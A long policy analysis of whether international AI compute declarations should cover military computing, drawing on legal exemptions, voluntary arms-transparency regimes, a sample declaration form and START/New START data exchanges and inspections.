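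Purpose can be hard to establish. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which matters because ordinary policing is not exempt. If an intelligence agency and a police force share a tool for searching video, lawyers could dispute for a long time whether the tool is exempt.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, opened for signature an AI convention that treats national security and national defense differently. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it applies to any type of entity. "Blanket" seems too strong, because countries must still conduct these activities in line with international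 human rights law and with respect for democratic institutions (European Commission, 2025). The convention sets no such conditions for national defense, because the organization's founding statute excludes defense from its work.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The panel assesses research and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither could require a government to declare anything.

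The international AI summits have produced looser texts. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed in November 2023, has no military exclusion. It had little need for one because its signatories promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI without taking on specific duties. At the next summit, in Seoul, the most concrete safety promises came from companies. Later declarations from Paris and New Delhi contained no request for governments to report their chips either.

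| Text | Basis of the exclusion | Effect in the shared data center |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues (proposal) | Who has authority over the work, and its purpose | Exempts AI that the ministry builds; covers the company's model and probably the site's license |
| EU AI Act | Exclusive purpose of a system | Exempts purely military systems; covers mixed ones |
| Council of Europe, national security | Purpose of an activity | Lets the country exempt security work, on conditions |
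| Council of Europe, national defense | Subject matter | Exempts defense work without conditions |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Subject matter | Leave out military uses; a shared model could fall on either side |

None of these exclusions depends on who owns the chips, so they are awkward models for a compute declaration, which has to count hardware regardless of what it is running. If drafters copied the European wording, a strict reading would exempt almost nothing, because the ministry's 5,000 chips could later run civilian work, while a loose reading would exempt any chips the ministry claimed were exempt.

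Drafters may copy it anyway, since lawmakers are used to regulating uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that prohibitions there address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

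An exemption would probably work better if it applied to specific hardware, such as chips on a military site or chips that a ministry has reserved by contract. The company in the example could then declare 20,000 chips, mark 5,000 as exempt and give no further details. This would still reveal the size of the ministry's share. To hide that, the ministry would need its own building, like the separate regions that AWS runs for secret American government work. The exemption is therefore easiest to apply where a government has already paid to keep its computers separate, and hardest at a mixed site such as the one the Army plans at Fort Bliss.

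### What governments have promised about military AI

Governments have discussed military AI in separate forums and made promises about how they will use it, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how armed forces design, validate or deploy it.

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The endorsing states promise to follow international law, test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise documentation that their own defense personnel can audit, but they do not promise to share it with rival states.

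The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have followed a similar path. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended in a call to action that both the United States and China supported. China did not endorse the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, and neither the United States nor China did.

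The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A follow-up resolution a year later provided for informal discussions in Geneva.

None of these texts calls for states to declare how many AI chips their armed forces have. Supporters of an exemption see this as evidence that a military register would go far beyond anything governments have accepted. The fall in support between The Hague and A Coruña strengthens their point, since the great powers declined to endorse even a non-binding document. But governments at these forums never voted on a compute declaration, so they have not rejected one. They were discussing how commanders should use AI in war, and a government could dislike foreign advice on targeting but still want to know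 the size of its rival's data centers.

### The 1963 test ban

Supporters of an exemption can point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which became possible because it left out underground tests. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban would have needed inspectors on the ground. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. Each government based its figure on how much uncertainty it could accept rather than on a technical calculation, and both knew that inspectors could also be spies.

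The two sides never agreed on a number, and they still disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. In July, after nearly five years of talks on a full ban, negotiators in Moscow set underground tests aside and finished the treaty in under two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could watch for those tests with its own equipment, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

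Leaving out underground tests also avoided a potentially endless argument. Opponents of a full ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness for cheating depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side could choose the assumptions that suited it. Military data centers would invite the same kind of dispute. A senator who opposed an agreement could always describe another way to hide a training run on a base. If the agreement exempted bases, its supporters would not have to rebut him.

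The objection is that testing moved underground. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, about three-quarters of them underground. The Soviet Union continued testing until 1990 and the United States until 1992, and both used underground tests to develop new warheads. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not enter into force until 1990. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force.

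Whether that makes the 1963 treaty a failure depends on what one wanted from it. The arms race continued, but radioactive fallout, which had frightened people around the world, declined sharply, even though France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

A civilian-only compute agreement would probably have similarly mixed results. It could do a lot to keep companies from carelessly releasing models that can help amateurs make weapons, or from skipping safety tests to beat one another to market. But the exempt sites matter most to anyone who mainly fears a rival's army, as underground tests did to people who wanted to stop the development of new warheads.

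The AI exemption is also riskier because training runs are harder to detect from abroad than underground tests were. Seismographs picked up the larger tests, so each superpower had some idea of what the other was doing in the exempt category. With a training run, outsiders might see at most that a building was drawing power and giving off heat.

Delay also matters more for AI than for nuclear testing. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a full nuclear test ban. Trager and colleagues hope that civilian AI rules will provide similar practice for military ones. But in twenty years, a small exempt cluster might be able to train models that no data center could train today. The 1963 treaty stated the aim of ending all nuclear tests but set no deadline. Negotiators who wanted a military exemption to be temporary would have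 to write an expiry date into the agreement.

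## The case for voluntary or partial declarations first

An agreement could cover military computing from the start instead of bringing it in later through an expiry date. It would ask for very little at first, perhaps a few approximate figures that governments give voluntarily, and ask for more once each side has seen the other keep reporting. Supporters of this approach may still consider a full register a good goal, but they doubt that governments that have never told each other anything about their military data centers will begin by handing over serial numbers.

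Voluntary declarations are appealing largely because a government can start at once. A president can publish a national total without a treaty, and can stop if nobody reciprocates. Officials would also get practice at preparing such declarations, which hardly anyone has done. Two agencies might both count the same leased servers, for example, or both leave them out. It is better to discover such a mistake in a voluntary report than in a treaty declaration, where a rival could call it a violation.

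States also have less reason to lie before limits exist. Suppose a state reports 40,000 military chips at that stage. If it wants to hide 15,000 of them three years later, during negotiations over a cap, it will have to explain where they went. Scher and colleagues similarly want states to use voluntary information-sharing, alongside their intelligence services, to learn about one another's large clusters before an agreement takes effect.

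### A path in stages

An appendix to the MIRI draft treaty describes how the United States and China might reach such an agreement in six stages, with declarations of hardware beginning in the first. Scher and colleagues present this scenario as hypothetical and say that they don't recommend it.

In stage one, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and AI research, make "limited declarations" of what they find, and fund research on verification.

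Stage two adds a confidential annual exchange in which the American and Chinese governments tell each other about their "high-consequence" AI systems, without handing over the models or their algorithms. They disclose each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, as well as the locations and capacities of data centers. They also warn each other before very large training runs. Other countries begin voluntarily reporting how many data centers and large models they have above agreed sizes, using the American and Chinese format as a template.

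Stage three is much more demanding. The United States and China negotiate the training ban, the consolidation of chips in monitored sites, the checks on chip use and the research restrictions, and they test verification methods on each other. The agreement takes effect in stage four. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe and then building it.

The appendix leaves gaps that matter for military computing. It doesn't mention armed forces or intelligence agencies. It lists data center locations among the details of high-consequence systems, so a government could argue that it need not declare a new military cluster until such a system runs there. It also sets no dates and no test of whether the parties have built enough trust to move on.

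The missing dates are the more serious problem. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that verification will probably get harder the longer an agreement takes. If better methods keep cutting computing needs by two-thirds a year, a developer could match today's results with 1/27 of the computing after three annual exchanges. A cluster too small to report in the first year might therefore matter a lot by the fourth. A staged path makes most sense for someone who expects powerful AI to arrive slowly or thinks governments will refuse anything faster.

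### Confidence-building proposals for AI

Most proposals for confidence-building measures on AI don't include declaring hardware figures. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) was an early attempt to adapt Cold War practice. Among other ideas, it suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous military vehicles, modeled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre mainly feared accidents and misread signals, and a count of chips would not do much to prevent either.

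OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab then held a workshop on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker et al., 2023), propose six measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels that show where content came from, joint testing exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. A published description might include how much computing a developer used to train a model, but none of the six measures would reveal to a rival what computing hardware a military owns.

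More recent work covers compute. Like the workshop, the 2025 MIRI paper lists US-China hotlines as an immediate step, but it also calls for countries with sizable AI capabilities to share the locations of large data centers. It urges governments not to build covert data centers in the meantime, and to fund trial verification with satellite images and public records. According to United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General has asked his disarmament advisory board to spend 2026 and 2027 reviewing confidence-building measures in security and disarmament generally.

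The idea of a voluntary compute declaration is new and has no track record. The closest evidence comes from forms that governments already fill in about their weapons, military budgets, troops and biological laboratories.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register in 1991, after a war against Iraq, which had armed itself largely through imports. Each year, states report how many tanks, armored vehicles, large guns, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles they exported and imported. The United Nations publishes the reports in an online database. States may also report what their own forces hold and what they buy from domestic factories, but in its latest request, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asks for this only from governments "in a position to do so" (UNODA (2026)).

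A compute declaration would resemble the optional part, which covers weapons an army already has. If a seller reports 50 tanks and the buyer reports 30, a reader can see that something is wrong, but nobody else reports an army's existing stock. International chip sales could be checked by comparing the two sides' reports, but this wouldn't work for chips that a ministry bought years ago or bought at home.

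More than 110 states a year reported to the Register in the early 2000s. UNODA first counted 65 in 2024, down from 74 the year before. Late reports apparently raised the 2024 figure to 71, and 75 states reported in 2025. For this year's round, slides from the secretariat of the separate Arms Trade Treaty list 68 reports plus another 4 as of late August 2026. The long decline seems to have stopped at around two-fifths of UN members.

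Counting reports understates the Register's coverage. UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 percent of the world's arms trade by volume, because the biggest exporters have reported fairly consistently. AI chips are also concentrated in a few countries, so compute declarations from a handful of countries could cover most of the world's hardware if the United States and China took part.

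One country's departure can do a lot of damage. China stopped reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. The complaint had nothing to do with the secrecy of China's own weapons. China returned in 2007. A form for declaring compute could run into the same dispute over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made.

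The United States has now left as well. A presidential memorandum of January 7, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the UN Register among 31 UN bodies from which the country is withdrawing, and defines withdrawal from them as ceasing to participate or pay. It gives no reason specific to the UN Register. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says only that the 66 bodies on the full list no longer serve American interests. The United States is the largest arms exporter by a wide margin, so the 90 percent figure will probably fall, although buyers may still report some American sales.

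A state can leave a voluntary scheme without giving notice or having to explain a violation. Under the MIRI draft, a party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and let the others remove or disable its chips. Being easy to leave helps make a voluntary scheme easy to join, but it also means that other states can't rely on receiving next year's figures.

### Military budgets

A second UN form, which dates from 1981, collects data on states' military spending. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* explains that it grew out of proposals for cutting military budgets. The cuts never came, and the form gradually became a transparency measure. This is roughly the reverse of the staged path, since states built the reporting system to prepare for limits and then kept it without them.

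Governments can choose how much detail to give when they report military spending to the United Nations. UNODA (2026) offers four templates: a long standardized table, a simplified one, a single figure, and a "nil" form for countries with no military spending. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) contains 62 reports. Of these, 23 used the long table, 23 the simplified one, and 7 a single figure, while 8 were nil reports and 1 used another format. There were 57 reports in 2024 and 64 in 2023, down from a peak of around 80 about twenty years ago.

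The list of reporting states does not include the United States, China, Russia, India or the United Kingdom. The first three account for more than half of world military spending, which reached $2.72 trillion in 2024. The United States didn't send in the form but publishes its defense budget in great detail, while China publishes far less. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a state has something to hide, and the same would be true of a voluntary compute form.

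The reports that do arrive vary a lot. Australia filled in the long table, which has separate lines for aircraft, ships, missiles and electronics, but put all A$14.07 billion of its procurement under "other". The published list also marks Kuwait and Liberia as having filed nil reports, though both have armed forces. This may be a clerical error, but the United Nations publishes what governments send and has no inspectors to catch even obvious mistakes.

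Five more states reported in 2025 than in 2024, probably because UN staff sent reminders in March and April and ran an online workshop for more than 40 officials. The trainers use a guide that explains how to fill in the form from budgets that governments have already published. This is a sensible way to get more forms, but it gives readers little that they couldn't have looked up.

Paperwork affects arms-trade reports as well. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, governments can tick a box to let UNODA use their annual treaty report for the Register. The share of reports with that box ticked rose from 39 percent for 2021 to 59 percent for 2025, according to the ATT Secretariat's slides. The Stimson Center (2025), examining why some governments keep their treaty reports private, mentions changes in policy but also in the staff who fill in the forms. Nineteen of the governments that had filed privately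 also sent the UN Register a public report in the same year, so at least some of the information they kept private was public anyway.

Small rises and falls in reporting seem to come from reminders and staff turnover, while politics causes the big drops. A short compute form that reuses figures ministries already collect could help with the small changes, but it could do little about the drops caused by politics.

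### Troops in Europe

The history of European military exchanges offers the best support for starting small, because governments began by announcing only very large exercises and accepted stricter measures over the next 17 years. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments on both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops and to invite observers if they wished. In 1986, in Stockholm, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of information about their forces, and a 1992 revision lowered the threshold for announcing exercises to 9,000 troops.

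The current version, from 2011, applies to the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which report to one another and not to the public. Each December they describe their units down to the brigade or regiment, with locations, numbers of troops and major weapons. They also exchange budgets and plans. The document is politically binding, meaning governments have promised to follow it without signing a treaty. It covers forces in Europe and Central Asia, so it doesn't require the United States to declare its units at home or Russia to declare those east of the Urals.

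The Vienna Document failed in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, Ukraine used one of the document's procedures to ask Russia about the troops gathering near the border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours, stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then called, and invaded about two weeks after the request. Russia has since stopped supplying its annual data, but most of the other participating states still exchange theirs.

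A legally binding treaty did no better than the voluntary document. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, set limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft and required a yearly data exchange. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023. The governments that have left European exchanges did so because their relations with the other governments had collapsed.

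Political change in the Soviet Union, and not only accumulated trust, could explain the progress between 1975 and 1992. The biggest steps came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and sought better relations with the West. Ten years of modest notifications had probably made inspection rules easier to draft, but they hadn't persuaded the Soviet government to accept inspections. On this reading, early compute declarations would help states prepare for a political opening but probably wouldn't produce one.

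### Biological defense

The closest model for military AI is a set of annual forms under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty bans biological weapons but allows research on defenses against them, and a laboratory that studies how to stop anthrax looks a lot like one that studies how to spread it. The convention has 189 parties, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but no inspectors. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, explains that the parties adopted the forms to make up for the missing verification by clearing up doubts about one another's biological activities.

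One of the forms, which the parties introduced in 1991, covers biodefense. A state first says whether it has a national program to develop defenses against biological weapons. If it does, it summarizes the program's aims and main research areas, and gives the total funding and the share that goes to outside contractors. It then describes each facility that devotes a substantial part of its resources to the program. The description includes the facility's name and location, the floor area of its laboratories at each containment level, the number of military and civilian staff, its sources of funding, and its policy on publishing results.

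The annual forms under the Biological Weapons Convention require a lot of information from defense ministries, yet many governments submit them. About two-fifths of the parties did so in the mid-2010s, and more than half have in recent years. An online filing system has probably helped. A small UN office in Geneva distributes the forms to the other parties, and UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024) links to a state's forms only if that state consents.

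Shearer and colleagues nonetheless list low participation among the scheme's weaknesses, along with doubts about whether the answers are complete and accurate, restricted access to many of the forms, and the small number of people who analyze them. The doubts about accuracy are well founded. The Soviet Union began filing in 1987 while it was running the largest biological weapons program in history. In 2001, rivals of the United States learned from the New York Times about secret American biodefense projects that the country had not described in its forms. One was a small germ factory in Nevada, which officials had built to see how easily terrorists could build one. The United States maintained that the work was legal, which may well be right.

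Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have tried for decades to add binding measures. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to facilities. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose biodefense and commercial secrets without catching cheats. In 2022 the parties set up a new working group, whose mandate covers transparency, verification and "possible legally binding measures" (UNIDIR, 2026). The convention's annual meetings in 2023 and 2024 held no substantive discussion, according to CBW Events reports on the talks, but the group's chair circulated a draft in the summer of 2025. The group was still meeting in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

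### Whether voluntary reporting became binding

| Regime | What states report | Who receives it | Participation | Did it become binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | Arms exports and imports; holdings if they wish | The public | 75 states in 2025; far below the early 2000s, and the US has left | Partly: a later treaty requires reports on the trade, but not on holdings |
| UN military expenditure report | Yearly spending | The public | 62 states in 2025; below its peak, roughly level since 2023 | No |
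| Vienna Document | Units, weapons, budgets, exercises | The 57 participating states | Most states, without Russia | No, though it gained compulsory-sounding inspections |
| Biological-weapons forms | Laboratories, biodefense programs, outbreaks and more | Other parties; the public if the state agrees | More than half of 189 parties; rising slowly | No |

The Register comes closest to a success. Twenty-three years after it was created, the Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in 2014 and made yearly reports on arms exports and imports a legal duty, largely for the same kinds of weapons. The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat (2026), but some important states are not among them. The United States signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not join, and Russia never signed.

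The legal duty has not produced complete reporting either. According to the ATT Secretariat, 68 percent of the reports due for 2024 had come in about ten months after the deadline. That rate is much higher than the Register's, but it covers only countries that chose to accept the duty. The number of reports is almost the same, with 78 under the treaty for 2024 and 75 to the Register in 2025.

None of the four ever made it compulsory to report holdings. Governments have been more willing to accept a duty to report what they sell than what they keep, except when a treaty also limited the weapons, as the conventional forces treaty and the START nuclear treaties did. For AI, this suggests that voluntary declarations could lead fairly naturally to compulsory reporting of chip exports. A compulsory count of military chips would probably have to wait for an agreement that gave each side something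 in return, such as a cap on the other's training runs.

This record suggests that voluntary disclosure doesn't deepen by itself, but it can still bring modest benefits with little effort. The Register gave researchers a public record of most of the arms trade, and the biodefense form gives other governments a list of laboratories to ask about.

### A one-page compute form

A voluntary form for military and intelligence compute could follow the biodefense form closely, with computing capacity and electrical power in place of laboratory floor space. The main change in the form below is that a state may count its unacknowledged sites without naming them. The threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents is close to the size at which Trager and colleagues would license a civilian data center. The answers are for an invented country.

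| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the government own or reserve AI compute for military or intelligence use? | Yes |
| 2. What are the main purposes? | Satellite image analysis, logistics, language models for staff |
| 3. What did it spend on this compute last year, and what share went to contractors? | $900 million; 60 percent |
| 4. What is the national total, in H100-equivalents? (Under 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; 10,000 to 100,000; over 100,000) | 10,000 to 100,000 |
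| 5. Which publicly acknowledged sites have more than 1,000 H100-equivalents? Give the name, place, operator and power capacity. | Northern Computing Center, near the capital; defense ministry; 30 megawatts |
| 6. How many other sites are above that size? | Two |
| 7. At sites shared with companies, what share does the state reserve? | One site; 25 percent |
| 8. Does the government expect any of these answers to change next year? | Yes, a third unnamed site |
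| 9. Who will answer questions from other governments? | An office in the foreign ministry |

A rival could learn more from the form than its vague total suggests. The named center could run about 21,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, $900 million would buy at most about 29,000 in a year, and fewer once the ministry had paid for buildings and power. If satellites found four large military data centers and the form listed only three, the rival would know to ask the foreign ministry about the missing one.

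The United States could fill in much of the page without revealing anything new. El Capitan would go on line 5 if the government counted it as AI compute, and France could name Asgard there. Amazon's cloud regions for Secret and Top Secret work might appear only as a number on line 6. Governments that wanted to disclose more could replace the band with an exact figure.

The bands are wide, however. A state could grow from 11,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents without changing its answer to question 4. Under the MIRI paper's assumptions about chip speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 106 days on the smaller holding and about 13 on the larger. The extra 79,000 chips would cost around $2.5 billion at the 2025 price, so the spending line should give some warning, but a government could spread the cost over several years or charge part of it to another program.

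Other governments would not learn where the unnamed sites are or what any of the machines are doing. A state that had trained a forbidden model at one of the two unnamed sites could still fill in every line truthfully. It could also lie by writing "one" on line 6, at the risk of being found out.

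## What START and New START data exchanges show

The United States and Russia have come closer than any other pair of rivals to what declaring military AI compute would involve. From 1994 to 2023, with a gap of 14 months between the two START treaties, they regularly told each other how many long-range nuclear weapons they had and where they kept them. Inspectors visited under both treaties, whereas a government that fills in a voluntary form can understate its secret sites fairly safely because no inspector will come to look.

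The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. After seven years of reductions, Article II let each side keep 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads attributed to them (US State Department, *START Treaty*). Most of what the two governments declared was therefore equipment they meant to keep and might have to use.

### The START declarations

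The declarations began with a Memorandum of Understanding that served as a database. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, it listed the number, type and location of missile launchers, missiles, bombers, support equipment and related facilities, along with the missiles' technical characteristics. The two governments had to exchange these figures before they signed the treaty, so each could compare the other's list with its own intelligence before accepting any limit. Under the MIRI draft, governments would instead hand over their registers up to 120 days after the agreement took effect.

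Neither side could look inside every missile, so START relied on counting rules. Each deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, even if it was empty. The treaty assigned each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight, whatever they actually carried. A new silo counted once its concrete was poured or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first.

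These rules made the total somewhat less accurate but let both sides calculate it. A compute agreement would do much the same if it gave each chip model a fixed value in H100-equivalents, regardless of how fast a particular machine runs in practice.

The two governments treated locations more carefully. They put the exchange of coordinates and site diagrams in a separate agreement, which the treaty's list of *Associated Documents* marks as confidential. The US State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* required coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude (a minute of latitude is just under two kilometers), and to the nearest second where similar sites were close together. Each side also had 30 days after signing to supply scale diagrams of the places inspectors could visit, showing boundaries and the road and rail entrances. They exchanged the first diagrams on August 30, 1991,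 the last day allowed, according to a treaty analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. A similar diagram of a military data center would show inspectors which buildings they could enter, but not where the racks were.

After that, the *Protocol on Notifications* required each side to keep the database current by reporting changes in the data within five days, with the date and location. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications*, an annex to that protocol, lists types of notification numbered up to 153. They cover events such as the start of work on a silo, the end of a missile's move between sites, an accidental loss, and damage beyond repair.

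START also required the two sides to share telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Telemetry mattered because, under another counting rule, a new type of missile counted as carrying at least as many warheads as it had released, or simulated releasing, in a single test. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the treaty banned encrypting telemetry or otherwise hiding it, with 11 exceptions a year. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be records of what a cluster had run. START is a weak precedent for sharing those records, since it required data from test flights but not from the daily operation of the forces.

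In a crisis, either side could suspend notifications and inspections while it dispersed its forces to protect them from attack. Afterwards, it had to send the missing notifications and updated data. This worked for missiles because the other side could count them again. The same clause in an AI agreement would create a serious loophole, because 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in about 28 hours, and an updated list of chips would not show that anyone had trained a model in the meantime.

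### New START's simpler exchange

START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect on February 5, 2011, and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side had to supply its first data within 45 days and update the database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). New START required unique identifiers for every missile and heavy bomber, whereas START had required them only for mobile land-based missiles.

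The biggest change from START to New START was in how warheads were counted. START assigned a number of warheads to each launcher, while New START limited deployed warheads directly and let inspectors check them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Bombers were an exception, since each counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Because inspectors counted the warheads on missiles, telemetry was no longer needed to check the limits. Baker reports that it stayed in the treaty largely because some senators still considered it important. For 2012, each country shared data on one missile launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*.

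Under New START, each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites such as storage depots and former bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* cites State Department totals from 2020 of 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications. The two countries' combined limit was 36 inspections a year, or 324 over nine years, so they had used practically their whole quota. They had also sent each other about 2,200 notifications a year, or six a day. This routine work between rivals continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

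### Following one missile

Suppose Russia builds a truck-mounted missile in 2015. When the missile leaves the factory, Russia gives it an identifier and reports it as a non-deployed missile at a named site. Under START, up to 30 American monitors would have lived near the plant to check what came out. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful, as Baker notes.

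The missile travels to a base, where a crew loads it onto a launcher. It now counts toward the limit of 700, and its warheads count toward the limit of 1,550. Russia reports the change within five days, and the missile appears as deployed in the next six-monthly update.

Some months later, an American team arrives in Russia at short notice and chooses this base. The Russians tell the team how many warheads are on each missile there, and the team picks one missile to check. A crew opens the front of the missile but drapes a soft cover over the warheads, so the inspectors can count them without seeing their design. If Russia declared four warheads and the inspectors count four, they have confirmed one entry in the database. If they count five, the United States can raise the discrepancy with a joint commission.

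The team checked one missile out of several hundred, but the Russians did not know which one it would choose, so they would have had to make every entry accurate or risk exposure at each visit. Inspectors at a military data center could likewise choose a few racks at random and compare the chips with the declaration, while the operators covered the screens and cabling. This would confirm that the chips were there without showing what they had computed.

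### What the public saw

The two governments told the public much less than they told each other. Under START, they agreed never to publish certain details and to delay the release of others.

| Information under START | Other government | Public |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | Yes | Twice a year |
| Weapons at each base | Yes | On request, from the US government |
| Coordinates | Yes | Never |
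| Site diagrams | Yes | Never, though the US Senate received copies |
| Identifiers of mobile missiles | Yes | Never |
| Most other changes and movements | Yes | After three months at the earliest |

For some messages, including those about moving mobile missiles, the sender could extend the three months for as long as it liked.

The parties kept more data secret under New START than under START. Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, reported in *New START Data Exchange* that a US official told him after the first exchange that all exchanges were classified and even general numbers might stay secret. He warned that the rest of the world might know less than it had under START. The State Department soon published totals, however. *START Counting*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers for the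 United States, and 1,537 on 521 for Russia.

A compute declaration could likewise be detailed but confidential, which would keep site lists from terrorists, criminals and third countries. Confidentiality would not reduce the danger that worries generals most, an attack on the data centers by the rival that receives the list. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that danger for their nuclear bases, but both also had submarines at sea that a list of bases would not help an enemy find. A military with only two or three large data centers has no comparable hidden reserve.

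### How the exchange ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, but the data exchanges and notifications continued for almost three more years. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He promised that Russia would still keep to the treaty's limits. By the next month, Russia had also stopped sending notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

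The State Department called Russia's suspension of the treaty "irresponsible and unlawful" in June 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. The United States withheld its own data and notifications in response. Both governments said they still observed the numerical limits, but they could no longer use the treaty to check each other's compliance.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump was noncommittal and wanted a new agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia replied that Britain and France should be covered too. The two countries agreed to restore high-level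 contacts between their armed forces, which had lapsed in 2021. Their negotiators also saw a need to start new talks quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026).

Those talks had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

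The written declarations continued after the inspections stopped, but they ended during the war in Ukraine. Losing declarations would be a bigger problem for compute. Missiles last for decades, so an old list of missile bases is still useful years after the exchange stops, but a list of AI chips from 2023 would be of little use for estimating a military's computing power in 2026.

### From missiles to chips

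The most obvious difference between missiles and bombers and AI chips is how many there are to count. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Amazon's planned capacity for its US government regions could run about 930,000 H100s.

Inspectors can check a large number of items by sampling. Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, measures a random selection of containers and aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Suppose a state declares 40,000 chips at a site but has secretly replaced 400 of them with dummies. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being real, so if inspectors check 230 chips, the chance that all of them are real is about 0.99^230, or 10 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least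 one dummy.

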